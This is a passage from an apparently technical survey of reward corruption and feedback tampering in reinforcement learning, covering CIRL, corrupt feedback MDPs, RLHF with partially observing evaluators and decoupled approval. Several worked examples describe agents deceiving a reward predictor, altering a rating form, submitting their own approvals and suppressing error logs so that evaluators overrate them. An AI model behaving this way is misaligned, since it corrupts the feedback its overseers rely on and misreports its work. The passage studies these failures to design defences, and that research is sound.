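Human actions are limited as a source of information because they are informative only about nearby states. On a grid, for example, if the agent can learn about a corner tile only from what the human does on that tile and its two neighbours, the condition allows just one corrupt tile on the whole grid.

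Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluation can solve the problem of faulty sensors under reasonably realistic assumptions, while ordinary rewards and CIRL probably cannot solve it completely. They expect agents that combine several sources to be safest, just as people learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements. But they also expect agents that use the safer sources to be harder to build. Agents that learn from ordinary rewards are often much easier to build than CIRL agents, which may be more feasible than agents that learn from stories or evaluations.

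### When a human's actions are misread

The verdict on CIRL bears on a dispute that Everitt and colleagues report from informal conference discussions. Some researchers argued that a CIRL agent is not vulnerable to corrupt signals, because it treats its observations as evidence about the reward and has no incentive to corrupt them. Others replied that the agent observes only the human's actions, which depend on the reward function just as a reward signal does, so it is as vulnerable as any other agent.

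Everitt and colleagues examined this with a two-state example. The states can be the house robot's kitchen and shower, and the human's two actions can be pressing a "leave" button and pressing a "stay" button. The robot can go to either room by itself or wait and let the human decide. If it waits in the kitchen, it stays there whatever the human presses. If it waits in the shower, "leave" gets it out with probability 1 − p and "stay" with probability 0.5 − p, but the robot does not know p. In the shower, it always perceives the human as pressing "stay". Two hypotheses explain this.

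| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of p | 0.5 | 0 |
| Room the human prefers | Kitchen | Shower |
| Perception in the shower | Faulty | Correct |
| Button the human presses | Leave | Stay |
| Button the robot perceives | Stay | Stay |
| Probability that the robot leaves | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

Both hypotheses predict exactly what the robot observes. If it considers faults less likely than correct perception, it will accept the second hypothesis and stay in the shower, which is the worst thing it could do if the first is true.

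The example supports CIRL's critics about the outcome, since the robot stays in the shower, but it also supports CIRL's defenders about the motive, since the robot stays because misleading evidence leads it to conclude that the human wants it there. Everitt and colleagues also point out that misleading a CIRL agent took a much more elaborate construction than misleading an ordinary agent, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable. In this example, the robot would notice the fault if it knew p. At p = 0.5, it would find itself outside the shower half of the time, even though "stay" never gets it out.

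The observation graph shows why the robot fails. The buttons do nothing in the kitchen, so all the evidence about which room is better comes from the shower. Making the buttons work in the kitchen would help only partly, because the robot would then have conflicting evidence from two rooms. To resolve the conflict, it would need either evidence from a third room or the knowledge that the kitchen was safe.

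Everitt and colleagues worked out this graph informally. A human's choice shows which of two outcomes is better, not how much each is worth, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to CIRL. They leave an exact condition for CIRL as an open question.

### Errors that follow the state being judged

The theorem fits faulty sensors well because a fault in the shower affects whatever the robot reads there but nothing it reads in the kitchen. Kumar and colleagues likewise treat corruption's dependence on the current state as crucial to tampering. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) decouples feedback by asking about a different action rather than a different state, and it also assumes that the corruption does not depend on what is asked about.

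Errors of judgement often depend on the state being judged rather than the state from which the agent asks about it. In the boat race, the scoring rule overvalues the lagoon. If the agent could query the scoring program about the lagoon from the starting line, or from a hundred other places, it would get the same wrong answer each time. All of those places would count as corrupt, and a majority vote among them would be wrong. Decoupled feedback can therefore help when feedback is insecure, but it does not make the original judgement accurate. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions, and note that quantilisation can still be used for them.

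The personal assistant that pushes an addictive game falls somewhere in between. Once the user is dependent, their ratings of the game are corrupt. If the assistant had asked beforehand whether they wanted to become dependent on a game, the answer would have reflected their original preferences. Here the error does depend on when the assistant asks, but a majority vote could still fail because the assistant may spend far more time with the user after they become dependent than before. The assistant would have to know to trust the early answers, which makes the early states safe states in the sense of the theorem.

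### Faults that affect many states

The number q counts corrupt states, so one physical fault can corrupt as many states as q allows. As with quantilisation, lasting damage to the sensor is a particular problem because it turns the ten rooms into 20 states, half of them corrupt. The condition then requires more than 20 observation points, but only 20 exist. If the broken sensor is consistently wrong, the agent gets two internally consistent sets of readings and cannot tell which is right without a safe state.

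Stories have a similar weakness because many of them may repeat the same mistake. If five independent stories are each wrong with probability 10%, a majority of them is wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five retell the same original, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Hearing a story in many places satisfies the condition only if errors arise in the places where it is heard rather than in the story itself.

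An agent might also produce the extra votes itself. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city that lets an AI system manage its water, traffic and public funding, and that collects residents' preferences through a web form. While experimenting with better forms, the system learns that it can submit any number of preferences itself. It soon approves all of its own actions, including the submission of these approvals, and the residents' real preferences have less and less influence.

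### Judging a state from outside it

Someone must also be able to judge states that the agent is not in. This is easy for the shower, since a person in the kitchen knows that a robot standing under running water is not cleaning the house. It is harder for a situation that nobody has experienced, or one whose description omits important details. The definition of a safe state hides this difficulty, because it requires every reading there to match the true reward. A laboratory can protect the sensor and the connection to the evaluator, but it cannot guarantee that the evaluator is right about a distant state.

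The evaluator also needs to know which state the question is about. In the model, the agent always knows which state a reading describes. Everitt and colleagues also rely on a finite number of states, which lets the agent visit all of them. A practical agent would have to generalise from the states it has feedback on to the rest.

### Agents that plan to mislead a reward predictor

Everitt and Hutter returned to decoupled feedback in their 2018 report with a *reward predictor*, which learns a reward function from human data and uses it to reward the agent. Human data can describe past, future or hypothetical situations, so the predictor can learn that switching off the cameras is bad before the agent does it. It can also avoid giving a high reward to a situation that looks good until data from a trusted situation confirms that it is good.

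Everitt and Hutter distinguish two reasons why an agent might corrupt this data. It has an *indirect* incentive if it prefers the corrupting behaviour for reasons other than its effect on the predictor. For instance, an agent might corrupt a plain reward signal by accident and receive a higher reward. Training on that reward raises the predictor's value for the behaviour, which leads the agent to repeat it. Decoupled data can break this loop, because data from other situations still gives the behaviour a low value.

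An agent has a *direct* incentive if it corrupts the data to mislead the predictor. Decoupled data may penalise this at first, but the agent can persist until the false data outweighs the rest. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, while feeding in false data earns nothing for 50 steps and 1 per step from then on. With a discount rate of 0.99, the return is 0.6 × 100 = 60 for honest work and 0.99⁵⁰ × 100 ≈ 60.5 for deception, so the agent gets a higher return by deceiving the predictor.

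At a discount rate of 0.9, honest work is worth 6 and the deception only about 0.05. At 0.99, the deception would also be worth less than honest work if the predictor took 100 steps to mislead, because its value would be only about 37. Everitt and Hutter mention both remedies and their drawbacks. A short-sighted agent is worse at long-term planning, and a predictor that learns slowly also responds slowly when people correct it.

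The 2017 theorems do not cover this kind of deception, because their CR agent reasons about the true reward directly and has no separate predictor to mislead. Everitt and Hutter therefore suggest combining decoupled data with designs that remove the direct incentive, such as planning with the current reward function or with the feedback that a fixed, safe policy would have produced. These designs also need decoupled data, because an agent with no incentive to corrupt its data can still be misled by data that is already corrupt, as the robot in the shower was.

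Everitt and Hutter call decoupled data a valuable tool that may not be enough in every situation. They leave open how rich the data has to be and how to measure its richness. The 2q condition is an answer for a finite world with a known limit on the number of corrupt states, but it has no established counterpart for a predictor that must generalise to situations nobody has judged.

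## The corrupt feedback MDP: feedback functions and queries as design choices

In the models so far, the only kind of feedback is a reading of some state's reward. The *corrupt feedback MDP* (CFMDP), which Kumar and colleagues introduced with their simulator REALab, allows any kind of feedback and lets the agent submit queries.

### The definition and one step of the protocol

A CFMDP is a tuple

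μ = (S, A, D, K, p, f, r, γ, c)

S and A are the sets of states and actions, p gives the probabilities of the starting state, f gives the transition probabilities, and γ is the discount rate. The true reward for action a in state s is r(s, a). K is the set of queries the agent can submit, and D is the set of possible answers. The corruption function c takes a state, a query and an answer, and returns the answer that reaches the agent.

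The agent designer supplies a *feedback function* δ(s, k), which gives the true feedback to query k in state s. Each time step then runs as follows:

1. In state Sₜ, the agent takes action Aₜ and submits query Kₜ.
2. A person or program, the *feedback provider*, produces the true feedback Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).
3. The world moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁, which depends on Sₜ and Aₜ.
4. The agent receives the observed feedback D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁).

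The corruption depends on the *new* state, so an action can corrupt the feedback on that action. Suppose the house robot steps from the kitchen into the shower and asks for feedback on that step. The true feedback is 0.1, but the sensor is wet by the time it arrives, so the robot receives 1.

The feedback function δ is not in the tuple because it belongs to the agent designer, not the environment. This is the main change from the corrupt reward MDP, where the agent always receives the state's true reward after corruption. A designer can reproduce this in a CFMDP by having the agent query each action it takes and setting δ = r. But the designer can also use a different δ in the same environment, so a proof that no agent can learn a task from corrupt rewards does not show that the task is unlearnable. Queries also let the agent choose what it gets feedback about, whereas in the decoupled version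 of the corrupt reward MDP, the state each reading described was random.

As in the CRMDP, designers have to assume something about the corruption. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* gives the example of a corruption function c that replaces every answer with the same constant, so the agent learns nothing from any kind of feedback.

### The personal assistant as a CFMDP

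For the personal assistant, r is still the user's satisfaction as judged by their original preferences. K contains every question the assistant could ask the user in words, as well as every action, so the assistant can ask about actions it has not taken. The corruption function c maps the answer that fits the user's original preferences to the one they actually give. The corruption depends on the user's state of mind and the information they have seen, so the state has to include both.

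Once the user is dependent, δ assigns 2 to a day of the addictive game, and c changes this to 9. For a day of help with work, δ assigns 6 and c leaves it unchanged.

A developer who trains on ratings sets Kₜ = Aₜ and δ = r. With another δ, the user might show the assistant how to answer an email or describe what they would want in a hypothetical situation.

### Feedback functions and the gains from corrupting them

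The same formalism covers five common kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Query | True feedback | What the agent could gain by corrupting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The action just taken | The true reward for that action | High readings at many later steps |
| Approval | An action | A number that is higher for actions the person prefers, given their long-term consequences | A high reading on the next step |
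| Value advice | An action | An estimate of the total discounted reward that follows | A high reading on the next step |
| Demonstration | None, or a hypothetical state | What the demonstrator would do | Behaviour that is easier to copy |
| Pairwise comparison | Two actions or two longer pieces of behaviour | Which of them is better | A learned reward that favours easier behaviour |

The assistant's first day, when the user is not yet dependent, shows how the three numerical kinds of feedback differ. The true reward is 6 for helping with work and 4 for pushing the game. Value advice would be 60 for helping and 22 for pushing the game, the true returns from continuing with each. Approval can be any two numbers, as long as helping gets the higher one.

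An agent that learns from rewards can gain from a long scheme, such as the 50-step deception of the reward predictor. Approval and value advice already take the future into account, so an agent that learns from them only has to maximise the next piece of feedback and has no incentive to start such a scheme.

A single action can still be enough to make training favour tampering with the feedback. Suppose the user's approval is 6 for drafting a report and 3 for altering the rating form so that it adds 5 to every entry. If the assistant asks about each action it takes, the observed approval is 6 for the report and 3 + 5 = 8 for altering the form, so training favours the alteration.

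Kumar and colleagues report this difference in their simulator, where agents can move the objects that store their feedback. An agent trained on rewards went straight to those objects and ignored its task. An agent trained on value advice mostly did the task, but picked up one of the objects when it happened to be next to it.

An agent trained on demonstrations left the objects alone. In theory, such an agent could benefit from making the demonstrations simpler. For example, an assistant could copy its user perfectly if it got them to send the same reply to every email. Kumar and colleagues think it is unclear whether the usual training method would teach an agent to do this. The method makes the demonstrated action more likely in the states the agent visits, but it does not reinforce the actions that brought the agent there. Corrupt demonstrations can still do harm, because an assistant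 that copies a dependent user will learn to open the game.

A comparison still identifies the better option if a fault adds the same amount, such as 5, to the value of both. Dependence on the game reverses the answer, because it raises the value of one option from 2 to 9 and leaves the other at 6. Developers usually fit a reward function to many comparisons and train the agent on it, so wrong answers can also affect behaviour that nobody compared.

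Such errors can be hard to notice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted the labels used to train reward models of up to 2 billion parameters. The reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but the standard accuracy measure hardly changed.

### Can corruption be fixed before the feedback is chosen?

The CFMDP fixes c before anyone chooses δ, but it seems that c should depend on δ, because the same fault can affect two kinds of feedback very differently. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a supervisor relies on inaccurate news. If the agent learns from the supervisor's approval, the news badly corrupts the feedback, because the supervisor approves of actions they would reject if they knew better. If the reward is the supervisor's bank balance, their false beliefs don't change it.

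Kumar and colleagues answer that a single c can cover both cases if the state records which kind of feedback is in use. They concede that this is difficult in practice, because a CFMDP state doesn't show how the feedback mechanism works unless the environment designer builds that in.

The two roles therefore overlap, since whoever writes c must anticipate the feedback functions that agent designers might choose. A comparison between approval and reward is only as reliable as the assumptions about how news affects each. Kumar and colleagues prefer their simulator as the main model partly for this reason. In the simulator, physical objects carry the feedback, and the simulated physics determines how an agent can corrupt it.

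The CFMDP also treats a lasting change to the feedback mechanism as a change to its outputs. An assistant might distort one rating or permanently change the user's tastes. Kumar and colleagues argue that these are equivalent whenever the observed feedback is the same, even though they seem different. If the user becomes dependent on day 10, the state records this, and c alters every later answer about games.

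The equivalence holds only for what the agent learns. Dependence harms the user even if the assistant never asks another question, so the true reward has to include that harm separately.

### Whose preferences count as the true ones

The formalism does not specify which influences on the user's preferences count as manipulation. Suppose the assistant shows the user a faster way to sort email, and the user comes to prefer it. Most people would call this learning, but a modeller who treats every change in preference as corruption would have to count the user's new ratings as corrupt.

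A more basic doubt is whether people have complete preferences at all. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises this objection to models in which an agent estimates a person's utility function. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there is no true utility function to estimate. Such a model can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not the possibility that they have none. The same limitation applies to a CFMDP, since r is part of its definition.

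An experiment by Wu gives some support for the doubt. People compared unfamiliar texts and then failed to notice 91% of the cases in which the experimenter secretly swapped their choices, which suggests that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them. The result may not extend to choices with higher stakes, since someone who does not care much which of two passages is better may have firm views about spending every evening on a game.

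Kumar and colleagues avoid these problems by assuming accurate feedback. This is reasonable for studying tampering, but it makes the amount of corruption depend on the chosen baseline. If a user would have answered 4 to one wording of a question and 7 to another, an observed 7 is corrupt relative to the first wording but not the second.

### One model of the person or a class of corruption functions

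Another approach is to treat the true reward as unknown and the feedback as evidence about it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that many kinds of feedback fit one such model. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options C. A *grounding function* ψ translates each option into a *trajectory*, meaning a course of behaviour by the robot. In the simplest version, a person with reward function r chooses option x with probability

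P(x | r) = exp(β r(ψ(x))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(y)))

where the sum runs over all options y in C. The person usually picks the better option, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

The options are obvious when someone compares two trajectories, but often they are implicit. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could have left it running. Jeon and colleagues treat switching it off as choosing the robot's trajectory up to that moment followed by standing still, and leaving it on as choosing the trajectory it would have completed. Pressing the switch thus shows that the person prefers standing still to whatever the robot was about to do. Punishment also involves an implicit comparison. Studies show that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so a punishment means that the robot did worse than the trajectory the person had in mind.

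The options also determine how much the robot can learn. In one of their illustrations, a robot has to cross a room with a rug. If a person prefers a path around the rug to one across it, the robot can rule out reward functions that favour walking on the rug. It learns nothing about the destination, since both paths end in the same place. The robot learns more from a demonstration, because the person could also have shown a path that ended elsewhere.

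In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. They also suggest treating the choice of feedback type as evidence. For example, a person who switches the robot off when they could have corrected it probably thinks a correction would not be enough.

All of these inferences depend on the formula being right. Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses equally likely: the user values an evening of work at 2 and an evening of games at 1, or the reverse. At β = 1, a user who prefers work picks games 27% of the time, and a user who prefers games picks them 73% of the time. Each evening of games therefore multiplies the odds that the user prefers games by about 2.7. After five such evenings, the assistant is 99.3% certain that the user prefers games, even if the user really prefers work and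 has become dependent.

The formula is a *likelihood*, the probability of the feedback given the true reward. Designers must choose it in advance, just as they must choose the direct learner's model of the user. Kumar and colleagues point out that many common likelihoods ignore the current state, though tampering depends on it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward function than one a designer would have written by hand.

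A corruption function, like a likelihood, relates true feedback to observed feedback. A Bayesian designer usually commits to one likelihood and derives the best inference from it, whereas a designer using a CFMDP looks for an algorithm that succeeds for a class of corruption functions, such as all those that add a fixed amount to every answer received in a given state.

A Bayesian agent can also assign probabilities to many corruption functions, but, like the CR agent in the ten rooms, it may still do badly in one of the worlds it considers possible. A guarantee for the whole class rules that out, but it does not cover faults outside the class, so a designer can be wrong about the class as well as the likelihood.

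Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian approach covers a broader set of problems, because it does not have to assume accurate feedback. They also say that, for many corruption functions, Bayesian learning would do better than an algorithm that simply maximises observed reward.

Much of this work uses *assistance games*, a family of models that includes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Early examples had about ten possible settings of the reward function or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible settings. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated game, and measures regret against a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned. Larger and more efficient methods still need an accurate model of how the reward relates to what the human does.

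### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In a CFMDP, corruption affects the answer, but the feedback provider knows the actual state and query. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. In their simulator, the provider's view of the world can be wrong, and they suggest extending the CFMDP to allow for this.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such corrupted inputs for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a developer fits a reward function to people's comparisons and trains an agent on it. In this model, the evaluator is honest and has a fixed true reward function, but sees only part of what the agent did.

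Let s be the sequence of states that occurred, G(s) its true return, and O(s) what the evaluator saw. The evaluator's belief B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability they give to each sequence s′ that might have occurred. They judge by the average return under this belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

The evaluator then chooses between two observations using the same kind of formula as in Jeon and colleagues' model. The standard algorithm assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats G_obs as the true return. Training then favours behaviour that looks good to the evaluator.

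Lang and colleagues define two errors for a policy. Its *overestimation error* E⁺ is the average amount by which G_obs exceeds G, counting cases where it is lower as zero. Its *underestimation error* E⁻ is the same in the other direction. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

- *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher E⁺ and looks better to the evaluator
- *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower true return.

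They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, at least one of these failures must occur whenever the partial view leads training to a suboptimal policy. In that case, training produces a policy that is optimal by G_obs but not by G. Compared with a policy that is optimal by G but not by G_obs, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The reason is short. Write J for a policy's average true return and J_obs for its average observed return. By definition,

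J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then, optionally, CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1. CUDA adds 10 if the installation succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts a further penalty, here 1. The evaluator sees only a log. If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent either stopped after installing them or hid a failed CUDA installation.

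The table gives the true and observed returns in two cases. In the first, CUDA installs 50% of the time and the evaluator thinks a short log is 50% likely to hide a failure. In the second, CUDA installs 10% of the time and the evaluator puts that likelihood at 90%.

| Policy | True, 50% success | Observed, 50% suspicion | True, 10% success | Observed, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
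| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With 50% suspicion, a short log looks like an even chance of a return of 1 or −5, which averages −2. Open failure has a return of −4, so training selects the policy that hides errors. That policy looks 1.5 better than it is, which is deceptive inflation.

In this example, suspicion above 5/6 removes the gain from hiding errors, but more suspicion can also cause overjustification. With 90% suspicion, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, but the evaluator mistakes the short log for a cover-up. Training therefore selects an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because the agent leaves its errors visible.

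### What an evaluator's beliefs can recover

A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could use them to interpret the feedback. Lang and colleagues work out how much the developer could learn this way from unlimited comparisons. The evaluator's choices depend only on average returns under their beliefs, so the developer could not distinguish two return functions that give the same averages, up to a constant.

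In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the true return is 11 in both cases. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, returns of 1 without suppression and 21 with it would produce the same feedback, because they also average 11. An agent that learned those values would suppress errors even though the developer had modelled the evaluator perfectly.

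Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small tests with simulated evaluators. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of the three to luck, because under their theory the feedback in that test leaves the return ambiguous. They also prove that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

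*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball, because a real evaluator doesn't assign probabilities to every sequence of events on a computer. In an early experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows what the evaluator believed can attribute the good rating to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did.

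In this model, the return is a weighted sum of the features. The developer can recover all returns if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough between observations. Suppose the evaluator always believes that a grasped ball was also lifted. The developer can then learn only the combined value of grasping and lifting from their ratings, not the value of a grasp without a lift. This matters if the robot can do one without the other.

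Developers do not have a list of the features people use. Lang and Forré prove that developers can use a different model in place of the true one if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They make a preliminary suggestion to build such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Their results are theoretical.

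Beliefs may also have to change as the agent changes. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) treats the agent and a monitor with a partial view as players in a game, and criticises earlier work for testing mostly fixed models. Such tests show little about how deception develops when training repeatedly rewards whatever gets past the evaluator.

### Hiding information from someone with the same goals

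An agent may have reasons to hide information from a human even if it shares the human's goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which both players see only part of the world. An assistant *interferes* if it takes an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward.

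They prove that the best assistant must sometimes reduce the information the human sees. The assistant may have private information that it can convey only through what the human sees, or the human may make more mistakes when given every detail. Removing information raises the shared reward in both cases, so a developer cannot treat every loss of information as a sign of bad intent.

A human who knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game can allow for what the assistant hides, so interference makes her less certain but not systematically wrong. Lang and colleagues have a matching result for RLHF, that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy and how the environment worked would give feedback with no gap between J_obs and J. They call this case unrealistic, and it is especially so during training, when the policy keeps changing.

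An assistant may also hide information to find out what someone wants. For example, a user might always choose the faster of two programs when she can see their speeds, whatever she thinks of their layouts. If the assistant hides the speeds, her choice shows which layout she prefers, but she may end up with the slower program. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer has this reason to hide information if the human can tell it her preferences directly.

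## Judging a different action from the one taken

An assistant that learns from approval has no reason to start a long scheme, but it can still gain from a single act of tampering, such as altering the rating form so that it adds 5 to every entry. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, a 2020 paper by Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, removes this incentive with a small change to the learning algorithm. The assistant takes one action and asks for approval of another, so altering the form no longer specifically raises the rating of the act of altering it.

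### Two draws from one policy

A simpler remedy would be for the user to rate each action before the assistant carries it out, so that the form would still be intact when the user rated the proposal to alter it. Uesato and colleagues start from this idea but consider it impractical because a person would have to be available at every step.

*Decoupled approval* has a similar effect without the wait. In each state s:

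1. The agent draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws a second action, the query k, from the same policy and independently of a.
3. The person gives their approval of the query, δ(s, k).
4. The approval arrives through the channel in the new state s′, possibly corrupted.
5. The learning algorithm uses the observed approval to make k more or less likely. It doesn't adjust a.

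The two draws can match by chance. If the assistant alters the form on 1% of steps, only 1% of the queries on those steps are about altering it. The other 99% are about other actions and get the same extra 5 points.

The agent never takes the action it asks about, so it can't observe what would have followed. The method therefore needs approval rather than ordinary reward, and it uses a discount rate of 0.

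In the decoupled version of the corrupt reward MDP, each reading described a randomly chosen state. Here the agent samples the queried action from its own policy in its current state, so the person mostly judges actions the agent is likely to take. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke used a related separation in their *counterfactual oracles*, question-answering systems that never learn from feedback on an answer a human supervisor has seen.

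### Why the corruption cancels

The proof assumes *additive query-independent corruption*:

c(s, k, d) = d + c_s

Here d is the true approval and c_s is a fixed number for each state. The altered form adds 5 to the rating of any action, so it fits this definition. The agent's actions can still determine how much corruption there is, because they affect which state it reaches.

An agent that asks about the action it takes will favour the action with the highest value of

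δ(s, a) + E[c_s′ | s, a]

If some action makes a corrupt state more likely than the best action does, a large enough c_s′ will make that action look better.

Decoupled approval avoids this, as the update rule for *policy gradients* shows. These methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy π directly. If d̃ is the observed approval and α the step size, the update is

θ ← θ + α d̃ ∇log π(k | s)

where ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. Since d̃ = δ(s, k) + c_s′, the average update is proportional to

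E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The second term splits into a product because s′ depends on the action taken, which is independent of the query. Its last factor is zero:

E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all queries add up to 1, so a bonus that is the same for every query cannot make them all more likely. The bonus therefore drops out of the average update, which is the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval. If the agent asked about the action it took, s′ would depend on the query k, and the expectation of the product would not factor into separate expectations.

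For this to work, the approver only has to prefer the intended action. They don't need to know anything about tampering, which matters because people can't be expected to recognise every way of interfering with a feedback channel.

The result covers the average direction of each update but not the policy that training ends with. Policy gradients can get stuck in a poor policy even with perfect feedback, and decoupling doesn't prevent this. For a policy that mixes two fixed strategies, Uesato and colleagues also prove that the average update never lowers the expected approval.

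### An example with two actions

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a world of two actions, here called "work" and "tamper". Approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering. After the agent tampers, the corruption adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next.

With ordinary approval, the agent observes 1 for working and 0 + 10 = 10 for tampering. With decoupled approval, the feedback on either query includes the extra 10 points whenever the agent tampers. If it tampers with probability p, the average feedback is 1 + 10p for working and 10p for tampering, so working scores 1 higher for every value of p.

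The table shows the possible updates at p = ½ for a policy whose single parameter controls the probability of tampering. All four rows are equally likely.

| Action taken | Query | Observed approval | Push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

The average push is −0.25, the same as with no corruption. Only the first and last rows occur under ordinary approval, and they average +2.25, so the agent learns to tamper.

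The corruption cancels only on average. In the last row, the agent still gets a strong push towards tampering, and the larger the corruption is compared with the approval, the more queries the agent needs before it averages out.

Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times on this example from random starting points. Decoupled policy gradients favoured working on more than 80% of steps in 95 runs, and ordinary approval did so in none. In the other five decoupled runs, the starting point was so unfavourable that the agent explored too little to learn.

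### When the corruption depends on the question

Uesato and colleagues believe that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails if there are *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about those actions themselves. The paper gives no figures for this case, but a small change to its example shows what can happen.

Suppose that tampering adds 10 only to the score of queries about tampering. Queries about work then average 1, while queries about tampering average 10p, so training reinforces tampering when p exceeds 0.1. Below that, the average update makes tampering rarer. An agent that starts by choosing evenly between the two actions has p = 0.5, so it will tend to end up tampering.

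The threshold is the difference in true approval divided by the size of the bonus. A bonus of 1,000 would lower it to 0.001. Decoupling still helps, since ordinary approval favours tampering at any p, but it now works only if tampering is rare enough at the start. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee could hold with high probability if the agent is unlikely enough to choose self-aggrandizing actions at each step. They leave the proof to future work, and how unlikely these actions must be depends on the size of the bonus, which the designer may not know.

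The addictive game is an example. Once the user is dependent, a query about the game gets 9 instead of 2, while a query about helping with work still gets 6. The assistant then learns to push the game to that user, whichever action it takes while asking. But a form that adds 5 to every entry does no harm, even if the change is permanent, because it doesn't favour any query over another and the difference between any two actions stays the same.

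The best action can stay ahead even if the corruption isn't additive. If the altered form doubles every entry, the gap between working and tampering widens. If it replaces every entry with a 10, those answers carry no information, but working still scores higher on any uncorrupted answers. The ranking would no longer hold if the form reversed the scale, so that higher approval came out as a lower number.

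### How Q-learning can bring the problem back

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the feedback for each query and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In the two-action example, Q-learning still often learned to tamper when Uesato and colleagues sampled its actions and queries independently.

They attribute this to *confounding*, in which a common cause makes two things occur together. Here the common cause is the policy, which changes during training. While the estimates favour tampering, the agent mostly tampers and mostly asks about tampering, so most of its answers about tampering come from periods when the feedback was corrupt.

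Suppose the agent tampers 90% of the time for half of its training and 10% of the time for the other half. It asks for feedback on tampering at the same rates.

| | Average answer while mostly tampering | Average answer while mostly working | Average of all answers | Average if both periods count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries about work | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Queries about tampering | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5 |

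Working scores 1 higher than tampering in each period, but tampering scores much higher when the agent averages all its answers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The remedy is an *importance weight*, which divides the step size by the probability of the query. An answer to a rare query then counts for more, and both periods influence each estimate equally. To keep the steps from getting too large, the agent has to ask about every action with at least some minimum probability. Policy gradients need no correction, because ∇log π equals ∇π/π, which already includes this division.

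Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the weights, the difference between the estimates for any two actions in a state converges to the true difference in approval. The estimates may all be too high by the same amount, but they rank the actions correctly.

They again ran each method 100 times from random starting estimates. With importance weights, the agent favoured working on more than 80% of steps in 98% of runs. Without the weights, it did so in 15% of runs, and with ordinary approval it did so in none. The unweighted version did better when its starting estimates made tampering unlikely, because the agent then rarely asked about tampering at the same time as it tampered.

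*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a similar effect in a game between an agent and its past self. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point on the next step, so an agent with a discount rate of 0 should never cooperate. In three of five runs, however, a Q-learning agent with that discount rate kept cooperating on about 80–90% of steps. The agent tended to repeat its last action, so when it cooperated, it usually also received the point earned by cooperating on the previous step. Setting the discount rate to 0 therefore does not guarantee a short-sighted agent.

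### Feedback stored in movable blocks

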